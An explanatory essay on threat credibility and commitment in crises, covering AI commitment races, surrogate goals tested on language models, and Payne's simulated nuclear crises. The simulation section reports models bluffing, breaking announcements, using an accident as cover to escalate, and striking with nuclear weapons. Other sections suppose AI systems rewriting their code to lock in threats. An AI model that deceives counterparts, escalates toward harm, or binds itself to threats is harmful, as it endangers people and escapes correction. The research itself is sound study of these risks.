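Leaders worry at least as much about how adversaries will see them. Nixon ordered his secret alert because he feared that the communists would take inaction for weakness. The American political scientist Daryl Press thinks such fears are mostly mistaken. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), he argued that leaders judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, and give little weight to whether it kept its word last time.

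Press tested this against records of private deliberations, including German planning before the Second World War and American and British discussions of Berlin and Cuba. Berlin is his most telling case. By his account, Western officials took Khrushchev's threats more seriously as the years went by, even though he let his deadlines pass. Press attributes this to the growth of Soviet nuclear forces.

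Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reached the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), using statistics on military disputes between states since the early nineteenth century. States that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges than states that had stood firm, even when the two were otherwise similar in the ways the researchers could measure.

Press studies how leaders judged each other once a crisis had begun, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo study whether a crisis began at all. Suppose a state has 20 rivals. If it stood firm in its last dispute, two of them think it weak enough to challenge, and if it backed down, eight do. Once a crisis starts, the challengers' officials will talk about missiles and troops, because they already considered the state's reputation when they decided to challenge it. A historian who reads only the minutes of their meetings will find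 little about the past, and will miss the six extra crises that backing down caused.

The statistical method cannot show what anyone was thinking. A state may back down because its army is in poor condition or its government is divided, and rivals may challenge it later for the same reason. Researchers can control for an army's size more easily than its morale. Backing down in a dispute can also mean giving way to another state's threat rather than dropping one's own. So the evidence that retreats invite challenges is fairly good, but it applies less well to an ultimatum that the threatener lets lapse while keeping everything it had before.

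### What a run of dropped threats should do

If targets do learn from the past, repeatedly dropping threats should damage a leader's credibility quickly. Suppose a target thinks a leader is equally likely to be firm, punishing 80% of refusals, or soft, punishing 20%. His credibility, meaning the chance of punishment as the target sees it, starts at 50%. After one dropped threat, the chance that he is firm falls to 20%, because a soft leader is four times as likely to drop a threat, and his credibility falls to 32%. After a second, his credibility is about 24%. If he then carries out a threat, it returns to 32%.

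The sum leaves out the size of the threat. A target that judged Trump's record on small and large threats separately would have believed his limited threats in 2026 and doubted the enormous ones. Press would add that Iran could reach the same conclusion without any record, by asking which attacks Trump could carry out without unacceptable consequences.

Ultimatums often fail even when the threatener has a good record. The political scientist Todd Sechser compiled a dataset of 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state threatened force to make another change something. Targets complied in about 40% of cases. In a later analysis, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann counted a threat as successful only if it worked without much use of force, and the rate fell to about 30%. States with nuclear weapons did no better, succeeding in about 20% of cases, compared with 32% for states without them.

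A success rate doesn't show how many refused threats the threateners carried out. If 40 of 100 threats succeed, the other 60 could all have led to war, or none could have. The rate does count against the idea that strong states' threats always work. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser suggested that strong states often fail because the target fears that giving in once will bring further demands, which a weak state is less likely to make.

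The dataset also bears on Fearon's prediction about democracies. Several earlier studies had found that democracies do better in crises. But Snyder and Borghard report that Alexander Downes and Sechser reviewed those studies and found that they relied on databases in which a large proportion of the cases contained no relevant threat. Downes and Sechser compared actual demands backed by threats of force in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) and found that democracies were no more successful than other states.

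### Whether it helps to look mad

A leader who expects to back down if refused can try to hide this by seeming unbalanced, as Nixon did. Roseanne McManus's *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021) examines whether this madman strategy works, using press coverage to measure leaders' reputations for madness. Such a reputation made it harder to deter other states from starting disputes. It sometimes hurt leaders in crises as well, though it could help under certain conditions.

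Her earlier article, *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), explains what those conditions might be. She distinguished leaders who seem unable to weigh consequences from leaders who weigh them but want something to an extreme degree, and madness that seems to cover everything from madness about a single issue. Comparing Hitler, Khrushchev, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi, she argued that the most useful reputation is for an extreme attachment to one particular goal, because an opponent can hope to satisfy the leader by conceding that goal. An opponent has little reason to hope that any concession will satisfy a leader who seems mad about everything.

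The same is true in the threat game. Let *q* be the chance that the threatener punishes the target even after it gives in. On average, the target loses 10 + 12*q* if it gives in and 12*p* if it refuses, so it should give in only if *p* − *q* is above 10/12, or about 83%. A leader who seems committed but reasonable might have a *p* of 90% and a *q* of 5%, a difference of 85%, which is just enough to make the target give in. A leader who seems wild might raise *p* to 95% but also raise *q* to 20%, so the difference falls to 75% and the target refuses.

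Samuel Seitz and Caitlin Talmadge made a similar argument from history in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020). Opponents often miss or disbelieve a supposed madman's signals, and he finds it hard to assure them that he will stop if they comply. Wheeler's puzzlement over the purpose of the 1969 alert is an extreme example of the first problem.

In *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), Joshua Schwartz reports survey experiments in which seeming mad gave a leader a limited advantage against foreign adversaries but lost him a good deal of support at home. For an elected leader, the domestic loss may cancel the gain, especially if the adversary can see that the leader's own public wants to restrain him.

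Trump's threats against Iran had a high *p* for small strikes, but Tehran had reason to think *q* was high too, because repeated pauses had ended in new attacks. A government that expects the bombing to resume anyway gains less by conceding, even if it fully believes the threat.

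## Would an agent that cannot back down do more harm or less?

Unlike these leaders, a bound agent would have to carry out its threat after a refusal, even if it no longer wanted to. Such an agent might be an official whose orders nobody can change in time, a missile system that launches without human involvement, or an AI system with the threat written into its instructions. Some strategists think that binding a threatener reduces harm, because targets believe its threats and give in. Others think it increases harm, because most of the crises described here would have ended in punishment if a leader had not been free to stop. Researchers who study how AI systems might bargain with each other have been trying to design commitments that do less damage when a threat fails.

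Binding someone completely is hard. When Schelling's house buyer bets someone that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller can offer that person a small payment to cancel the bet. The other bettor may accept, because he wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000, and then the buyer can pay more. Fixed instructions bind an agent more tightly. Schelling thought that if a company's directors authorize an agent to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the buyer wins, because the seller cannot persuade anyone to raise the limit.

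### The case for binding

If the target is sure that it will be punished, and the punishment is worse than giving in, it gives in and the threatener never has to punish anyone. Around 1960, the American strategist Herman Kahn took this reasoning to its limit with a thought experiment about a "doomsday machine", a computer that would destroy all human life if an enemy crossed a stated line. An enemy might doubt that a president would order such a thing, but the computer would act without an order. A single malfunction of a real doomsday machine would kill everybody.

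During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that partly automated nuclear retaliation. Accounts differ, according to Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* Once someone had switched it on, its sensors would look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one and the General Staff sent no order to halt within a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour, the system would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker, who could still decide not to fire.

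Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether people find a nuclear threat more believable when a machine will carry it out. In September 2023 they asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Everyone answered questions about this version. Half then read that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of such an attack, and that the final decision would be his. The other half read that an AI system would launch the weapon automatically and that a computer would make the final decision. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

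With the explicit threats, the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. People who read about the AI system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and the chance of a launch by mistake about 13 points higher. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11% of the other group.

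In February 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people and left out the sentences about who made the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant. That October they tested this milder version on 117 Members of Parliament. The MPs' average estimate of the chance of nuclear use was 34% after the vague warning, 38.5% after Putin's explicit threat and 39% after the automated one. Although automation barely changed their estimates, they were about 9 points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when nobody could reason with the decision-maker, or that they thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

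Of these groups, the MPs are the closest to the people who would make the decision, and they did not treat the automated threat as certain. They put the chance of nuclear use at about two in five, even though they knew from the scenario that the launch system was on, which a real government would have to find out for itself.

### Counting the punishments

Targets should refuse less often when an agent cannot back down, but the agent will then punish every refusal that remains. The following example shows how far refusals would have to fall for such an agent to do less harm. The refusal rate for the ordinary leader is close to the one in Sechser's dataset of threats, and the other numbers are invented.

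| | Ordinary leader, 100 threats | Bound agent, 100 threats | Bound agent, 150 threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets that refuse | 60 | 10 | 15 |
| Punishments | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Targets that give in | 40 | 90 | 135 |

The ordinary leader makes 100 threats, of which targets refuse 60. He carries out one in five of those, which makes 12 punishments. A bound agent must carry out every threat that is refused, so if it also makes 100 threats, it punishes less often than he does only if fewer than 12 targets refuse. But threats that work are tempting to repeat. If the bound agent makes 150 threats and 10% of targets refuse, it punishes 15 times, more than the ordinary leader, even though its threats succeed far more often than his.

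Suppose an ordinary leader makes *N* threats, targets refuse a share *r* of them, and he carries out a share *c* of the refused threats. He punishes *N* × *r* × *c* times. An agent that cannot back down punishes every refusal, so if it makes *M* threats and targets refuse a share *s*, it punishes *M* × *s* times. It punishes less often than the leader only if *s* is below *r* × *c* × *N*/*M*. For example, if the leader punishes after 12% of his threats, *s* must be below 12% when each makes 100 threats, and below 8% when the leader makes 100 and the agent makes 150.

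The bound agent's own interest would not keep it below the limit. In the threat game, it gains 10 when the target gives in and loses 4 when it punishes, so it comes out ahead on average as long as fewer than 10 in 14 targets (about 71%) refuse. If between 12% and 71% refuse, it would gain from making threats while punishing more often than the ordinary leader.

A fair comparison should also count the size of the punishments. A leader who carries out one refused threat in five has to threaten a loss of more than 50 to make a target hand over land worth 10. A bound agent whose threats the target fully believes needs to threaten only a little more than 10. Twelve punishments of 50 do 600 in damage, while fifteen of 12 do 180, so binding could increase the number of punishments and still reduce the total damage. This is the best argument for binding, but it works only if targets are convinced.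 If they doubt the binding as much as the MPs did, the bound agent also has to make large threats, and it will carry out every one that is refused.

Some targets might keep refusing because they would rather suffer the punishment than give in, as Le Duc Tho claimed of North Vietnam, and making the punishment certain doesn't change that. Others might fear that giving in will bring further demands. Some may not understand what they have to do, since a demand as vague as Kissinger's in August 1969 is hard to meet even for a willing government. In the table, binding has to cut the refusal rate by more than 48 points. Automation cut the MPs' support for defying Russia by only about 9 points, though the two figures measure different things.

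A bound agent may also punish someone who did not refuse. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. Suppose only 8 of 100 targets refuse the bound agent, but it wrongly decides that 5% of the other 92 have refused too. It then punishes between 12 and 13 times on average, which removes its advantage over the ordinary leader. An ordinary leader can make the same mistake, but he has a chance to notice it before he acts.

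### What binding takes away

Leaders learned a lot between the refusal and the time they would have had to act. Khrushchev found out that his allies would not share the burden of an embargo, and Obama received the Russian offer. If Trump had been bound by his ultimatum of 21 March 2026, he would have attacked Iran's power plants two days later, before the talks that produced the April ceasefire.

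Defenders of binding can reply that a bound leader would have been more careful about making the threat. That is a reasonable point about Khrushchev, who improvised his first ultimatum. It is a weaker point about Nixon, who seems to have meant his threat. If he had been bound in 1969, he would probably have bombed North Vietnam that November.

The danger grows when the target can bind itself too. Schelling imagined a society in which anyone can make an offer final by adding "cross my heart". Whoever speaks first wins, because the other person can only take the offer or leave it. But if they bargain by letter and an offer becomes binding when signed, the buyer may sign an offer of $16,000 while the seller is signing a demand for $19,000. Neither can then change his price, so there is no sale although both wanted one. Schelling noted that someone known to be unreachable has an advantage here,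 because the other side can't stop him from committing by telling him that it already has.

In 1982 the economist Vincent Crawford built a model of bargaining in which each side announces a demand and learns only afterwards how much it would lose by backing down. As an invented example, suppose two states are dividing 10, and each can ask for half or announce that it will accept nothing less than 8. An announcement has an even chance of sticking, and otherwise the state can drop it without loss. If only one announcement sticks, that state gets 8 and the other gets 2. If neither sticks, the states share the 10 equally, and if both stick, both states get nothing.

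If its rival asks for half, a state gets 6.5 on average by making the announcement and 5 by asking for half. If the rival makes the announcement, the state gets 3.75 on average by doing the same and 3.5 by asking for half. So each state does better to announce, whatever it expects the other to do. But when both announce, each gets 3.75 on average instead of the 5 it would get if both asked for half, and their commitments conflict one time in four.

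### Commitment races between AI systems

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could rush into such collisions. He considers agents that choose actions only by their future consequences, ignoring how the situation arose. These agents will threaten anyone who might give in, and will give in to any threat they believe. When two of them interact, the one that commits first can therefore control the other, so each has a reason to commit before learning much about the other or thinking carefully about what to demand.

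In his main example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, and years later discover that they define bullying differently. One system's standard is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and it counts any demand above that as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 12 units of something and the first system can use only 6. The Nash rule gives each system 6, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the first 4 and the second 8. If the first insists on 6 and the second on 8, they are 2 units short, and each is committed to punishing the other as a bully.

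People rarely get locked into fights in this way because, Kokotajlo argues, they cannot easily commit themselves, whereas an AI system could do so by altering its code and could more easily convince others that it had. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how badly that would have gone if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. He also suggests that some AI systems may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. But he doesn't claim that disaster is likely, and he ends by saying that he is not certain the problem is big.

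*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post, argues that artificial superintelligence would find a way out of such races. Within days, the author added a note about a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a similar collision in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems each create a successor that is bound to demand 60% of some resource. Each can check what the other has done only after a delay, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

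### Writing the exceptions in advance

One fix is to let the agent back down in circumstances it names beforehand. For example, each of two AI systems could demand 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that each may expect the other to exploit this exception by demanding more, and so may prefer to have no exception.

Exceptions reduce a threat's credibility by the chance that they will apply. In the threat game, the target gives in only if it sees more than an 83% chance of being punished, so an otherwise certain threat can have exceptions that apply up to about 17% of the time. If the punishment is 40 instead of 12, that limit rises to 75%. But if the target can trigger an exception whenever it likes, it will, and the threat won't work.

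A bound agent by definition cannot reconsider its threats the way the leaders in these cases did. It could still follow a written rule that covers some of their reasons for reconsidering, though the drawbacks of such a rule vary a good deal.

| Why leaders held back | Rule for a bound agent | What the rule costs in credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing was no longer worth it | Stop if punishing does not pay | Almost everything, since it seldom pays after a refusal |
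| Retaliation looked too dangerous | Stop if the target can do more than a stated amount of harm | A lot, because the target will arm itself or pretend to |
| Another solution appeared, such as the Berlin Wall | Stop if the aim has been achieved some other way | Little, if outsiders can check |
| The target offered part of the demand | Accept a stated part | Nothing, but the target will offer only that part, which becomes the real demand |
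| Voters, allies or a legislature objected | Stop if the legislature votes against it | As much as the chance of such a vote, which the target may try to influence |
| The punishment was unacceptable | Never use nuclear weapons or flood farmland | Nothing for what remains, but a smaller punishment has to be more certain |
| Talks had begun | Allow one extension of fixed length | Little, though the target will use all the extra time |
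| The evidence of refusal might be wrong | Stop if a second check disagrees | Little, unless the target can fake the evidence |

An agent that cannot back down can avoid some of these harms by considering, before it makes a threat, how the target might retaliate, whether its own allies agree and what it is willing to do to civilians. If it dislikes the answers, it can decide not to make the threat. This does not reduce its credibility. But some of the reasons in the table arise only when the target refuses, because the refusal may reveal that the target is much tougher than expected. And no one can write a rule in advance for an unexpected way out, such as the Russian offer over Syria.

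Leaders are also bad at keeping exceptions narrow. Trump set a deadline for Iran in March 2026 and extended it three times. A rule limiting him to one extension would have let Iran count on that extra time, but it would also have made the final date more believable.

### Exceptions that do not reward refusal

An exception does not make a threat less credible if it leaves the target no better off than giving in would have. Suppose a target has refused in the threat game, and the bound agent may still accept the land if the target adds a fine of 1. The target then loses 11 and the threatener gains 11. Both prefer this to the punishment, in which the target would lose 12 and the threatener 4. The target has still done worse than if it had given in by the deadline and lost 10, so the exception gives it no reason to refuse, whereas dropping the threat would.

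DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, apply the idea to computer programs that bargain for their owners and can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first owner gets 3 from the first slot and 1 from the second, and the second owner gets the reverse. Both get 1 from a third slot, and nothing if the assistants choose differently. If each owner thinks the other's program will demand that owner's favourite slot but yield to a program that never yields, both submit programs that never yield, and the meeting doesn't happen.

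The remedy is to add a clause to both programs. If the other program contains the same clause and the two would otherwise clash, both switch to the third slot. Each owner then gets 1 instead of nothing. An owner would also have got 1 by giving way completely, so neither can use the clause to win a better deal by being stubborn. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that owners will prefer to include such a clause, as long as they don't expect the other program to punish them for it. Their result requires each program to be able to read the other exactly. Governments cannot read each other's orders this way, though two AI systems might be able to.

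Less exact commitments can also allow quick agreement. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, finds that when conceding carries a penalty but the two sides can renegotiate, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once. This suggests that some collisions happen because the parties are strangers. Washington and Hanoi had little experience of reaching agreements with each other in 1969.

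Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer coined the term "safe Pareto improvement" for a change in how two sides bargain that leaves neither worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. For example, two parties about to fight over a territory could tell their representatives to draw lots for it instead, giving each side the same odds it would have had of winning the war. This would avoid the deaths of a war, and neither side would have to admit that its claim is weak.

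*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) discusses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, both lose 9. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, each gets 3. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, but a driver who expects the other to swerve anyway would rather have 5 than an even chance of 5 or 1.

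Instead, each driver secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", after both have bound themselves to act on the result. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash 5 times in 12 and otherwise both swerve, so each loses 2 on average instead of 9. The other results improve or stay the same, because the second driver has an extra move that is worth 8 to the first, who gives part of that back. The new scores keep the same proportions as the old ones, so neither driver, however stubborn, has a reason to write anything other than what he would have done on the road.

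This method needs a bargain that both sides can enforce, payments between them and some surplus to share. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made such improvements available much more often. But governments in the middle of an ultimatum rarely trust each other to pay. The method reduces the damage when neither side backs down, but it does not stop one side from threatening the other.

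### Giving threats a harmless target

A target can protect itself without a joint agreement by adopting a surrogate goal, an idea Tobias Baumann described in 2017. Suppose Bob has an AI agent to run his business, and a rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob unless his agent leaves the local market. Bob instructs the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The agent is just as likely to give in, so she loses nothing by switching, but if it refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

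In the threat game, the target's agent would treat the threatener's loss of 4 as though it were a loss of 12 to its own side. It would give in as readily as before, but if it refused, a bound threatener would carry out the threat and hurt only itself. Bob, the target, could instead bind his agent never to give in, but that would take away what Alice, the threatener, hoped to gain, and she might threaten him anyway.

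Alice has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, since a real one works equally well. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to real threats, but that would be risky if Alice didn't know about the surrogate goal.

The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that someone who expects the surrogate goal to absorb the harm has less reason to let their agent give in, and may make it more stubborn or demanding. Threateners who foresee this may refuse to switch to the harmless threat. The Center therefore suggests that the surrogate goal may have to be adopted before deciding how hard to bargain. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident, for example by forbidding an AI system to change its goals without human approval and then leaving it in a crisis where it cannot reach anyone.

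In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent firm threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the firm threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also included a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, to check that the model did not give in to everything. They ran each scenario 20 times and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

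They tried four methods:

- A single prompt explained the idea and told the model to adopt the surrogate goal.
- Fine-tuning trained the model further on examples of the behaviour they wanted.
- A three-step procedure had the model decide whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and then respond to the rewritten version without seeing the original.
- A variant of that procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

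Fine-tuning came closest to the original behaviour, the three-step procedure was just behind, and the single prompt was far worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects, changing the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5% on a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and the single prompt by more than 10% when the models had to answer without reasoning first.

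These results come from models that were already old when the paper appeared. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024 and ran the other methods on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In early trials some models never gave in, which would have made the test meaningless, so the researchers adjusted the prompts until the answers varied. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many of the threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results for the three-step procedure. The models could only give in or refuse, and had no option to bargain, call the police or answer the rumours.

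The experiment also tested only the target's side of the arrangement, since no threatener had to choose between burning money and doing real harm. Each threat had a single obvious substitute, which would be hard to find in a dispute between several governments. For example, Trump's threat against Iran's power plants also put pressure on the Gulf states, because they expected Iran to retaliate against their power plants. A harmless substitute that mattered only to Iran would not have pressured them.

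## What AI models do with threats in simulated crises

In the surrogate-goal experiments, language models played the target of a threat, but other researchers have had models play the leaders who make the threats. These simulations offer some evidence of how often a model announces drastic action and then does less. The most detailed is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers through a crisis.

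Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more nuclear warheads and a young, Harvard-educated president. State Beta had a larger army and a leader with a reputation for being unpredictable. One of the seven scenarios was a standoff like the one over Berlin. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

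On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public announcement and an actual move, which could differ. Both came from a ladder of 30 options: eight kinds of concession, a return of all forces to their pre-crisis positions, eleven kinds of diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten nuclear steps. Payne scored each option, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, but showed the models only the descriptions. A full-scale conventional assault scores 80, a first tactical nuclear strike 450, and a threat to destroy major cities 850. Both sides moved at once and then learned each other's announcements and moves. The side with the higher-scoring move gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

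### Announcements and moves

Payne counted a move as matching the announcement if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

| Compared with the announcement, the move was | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | 71.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Milder | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| More severe | 17.8% | 24.2% | 9.9% |

After adjusting for the number of turns each model played, about one move in six was milder than the model had announced, and about as many were more severe. An agent bound to its announcements would never have made a milder move. But these announcements were not quite threats, because the opponent learned of them only after both sides had moved and so had no chance to comply first. A milder move was therefore closer to a bluff or a change of mind than to a threat dropped after a refusal.

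The 50-point margin also counts many broken announcements as kept. The conventional options all score between 3 and 100, so a model could announce all-out conventional war (100) but only exchange artillery fire at the border (60), and the two would still count as a match. Neighbouring nuclear options are 50 to 150 points apart, so a difference of even one step almost always counts as a mismatch.

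Payne's finding that Claude built trust at low stakes and then broke it may depend on how the turns were sorted. Claude matched its announcements 84% of the time below a score of 200. Between 200 and 500, 70% of its moves were more severe than it had announced, and above 500, 60% were. Payne seems to have sorted the turns by the move Claude made. If so, a turn on which Claude announced a nuclear strike but only put its forces on alert went into the low group, and the high groups contained few threats that Claude had dropped. The figures would then show that Claude's most severe moves often went beyond its announcements, but not how often it carried out its most severe announcements.

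Accidents also make the counts less certain. To imitate the confusion of a real crisis, the program replaced 46 nuclear-level moves with moves one to three steps more severe. In a list of GPT-5.2's last moves in one game, Payne records an announcement of 725 and a move of 1,000, although the model chose 725 and an accident raised it to 1,000. If he counted the other accidents in the same way, they could account for up to 46 of the roughly 105 moves that were more severe than announced.

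### Threats with conditions attached

The models also made conditional threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y". Payne counted 285 of these. After 77 (27%), the opponent made a milder move on the next turn, and after the other 208 it kept up the pressure or increased it. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude only 34, but their success rates were almost the same, at 27% and 29%.

Payne concludes that the threats failed more often than they worked. But he does not report how often opponents made a milder move when nobody had threatened them, so we cannot tell whether the threats had any effect. A milder move was also not always a concession, since following a nuclear strike with a conventional assault counted as a milder move. Acting worked no better than threatening. Opponents made a milder move after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which included signals and threats as well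 as strikes.

The 27% measures what the target did next. Payne does not count how often the models carried out a conditional threat after a refusal, which is the figure that matters most for comparing them with Khrushchev or Nixon. He does write that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back its threats with comparable action in games without a deadline. In one of these games, it warned that it would answer further advances or nuclear use with "appropriate measures", a phrase as vague as Nixon's "measures of great consequence". On the same turn, Claude used a tactical nuclear weapon, while GPT-5.2 only announced that it was considering nuclear weapons. In another game, Claude's written assessment described GPT-5.2's side as "systematic bluffers". GPT-5.2 thus lost credibility, as the arithmetic of repeated dropped threats predicts.

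### No concessions

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest was a symbolic gesture of restraint. The most accommodating move they made was returning all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, or on about 7% of moves. Payne suggests that training may make capitulation harder to learn than escalation, or that the models' reasoning treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Tangermann, in *Something Very Alarming Happens When You Give AI the Nuclear Codes*, quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on an earlier simulation: "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation."

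An agent can drop a threat without conceding anything. Khrushchev gave up nothing he already held when he let his first Berlin deadline pass, and Nixon gave up nothing to Hanoi by keeping his bombers on the ground in 1969. On Payne's ladder, both would count as doing less than they had announced. The models often did the same, breaking their announcements freely but never offering their opponents anything. By contrast, an agent bound to carry out its threats could still be willing to give away land it had never threatened to fight for.

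One of the eight unused options was to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire. Leaving it unused closed off one way leaders get out of a threat, which is to trade it for something. Obama traded his for most of Syria's chemical weapons, and Trump traded his March 2026 ultimatum for a ceasefire.

The models also passed up an excuse for backing down. In Schelling's account, a threatener who backs down needs a reason that the other side will accept. After an accident, the program privately told the affected model that the escalation was unintended and prompted it to consider telling its opponent, but no model did. In several games, Claude reasoned that its own accident was useful cover for escalating further.

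### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the end won. The table leaves out wins in games a model played against itself.

| Model | Average move, no deadline | Average move, deadline | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
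| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn but won with a tactical nuclear strike. It had reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover" and that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

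Opponents that relied on GPT-5.2's record misjudged what it would do. On turn 18 of a 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 made a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19, Gemini predicted another conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's pattern of not doing what it said, but GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini would have done better to follow Daryl Press's advice and consider what GPT-5.2 had at stake at that point rather than its record.

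GPT-5.2's change resembles Nixon's between 1969 and 1972. Both held back while a tolerable outcome still seemed possible without an attack, and struck when holding back seemed likely to mean losing. That fits the calculation view. But the models could not put off a threat in the most common way, by setting a new deadline, as Khrushchev and Trump repeatedly did. Payne's program ended the game on a fixed turn.

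The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. Two of them were about national survival, while the games without deadlines were about alliances and shifting power. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the story. He suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards a model for answers people rate highly, and that this training sets a threshold that enough pressure can overcome. He says nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

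### What the game rewarded

The instructions pushed the models towards standing firm. In the alliance scenario, Payne told them that backing down would set off a cascade of defections. In another, he told them that losing meant the end of their government and that, although the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, they had to consider all options. In a third, he said that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4 of that scenario, the only time a model did so in the tournament.

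The scoring also rewarded escalation, since higher moves gained territory and civilian deaths did not count. A threat to destroy cities gained territory whether or not the opponent believed it, and gained a great deal once either side had used a nuclear weapon. In Schelling's threat game, by contrast, a threatener wins the land only if the target gives in. Claude reached exactly 850, the threat to cities, in 10 of its 14 games and never chose to attack them. Payne interprets this as a limit Claude set for itself, but Claude could also win without attacking cities.

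*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the accident rule because accidents could only make moves more severe. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, two of them because an accident escalated a less severe move that GPT-5.2 had chosen. Payne also reports this, but some of his totals still attribute those two wars to GPT-5.2.

Payne also concedes that 21 games are too few to support all his findings statistically. A more important limitation is that no humans played the same game. People who had read that backing down meant ruin, and who scored points only for territory, might also have used nuclear weapons in nearly every game.

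Some evidence suggests that a simulation's rules strongly affect how models behave. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had models play two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, describing their moves in their own words instead of picking them from a list. The states avoided war, and did so again when the researchers gave one side additional tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson made only a few runs of each version, and caution that they cannot tell whether the goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

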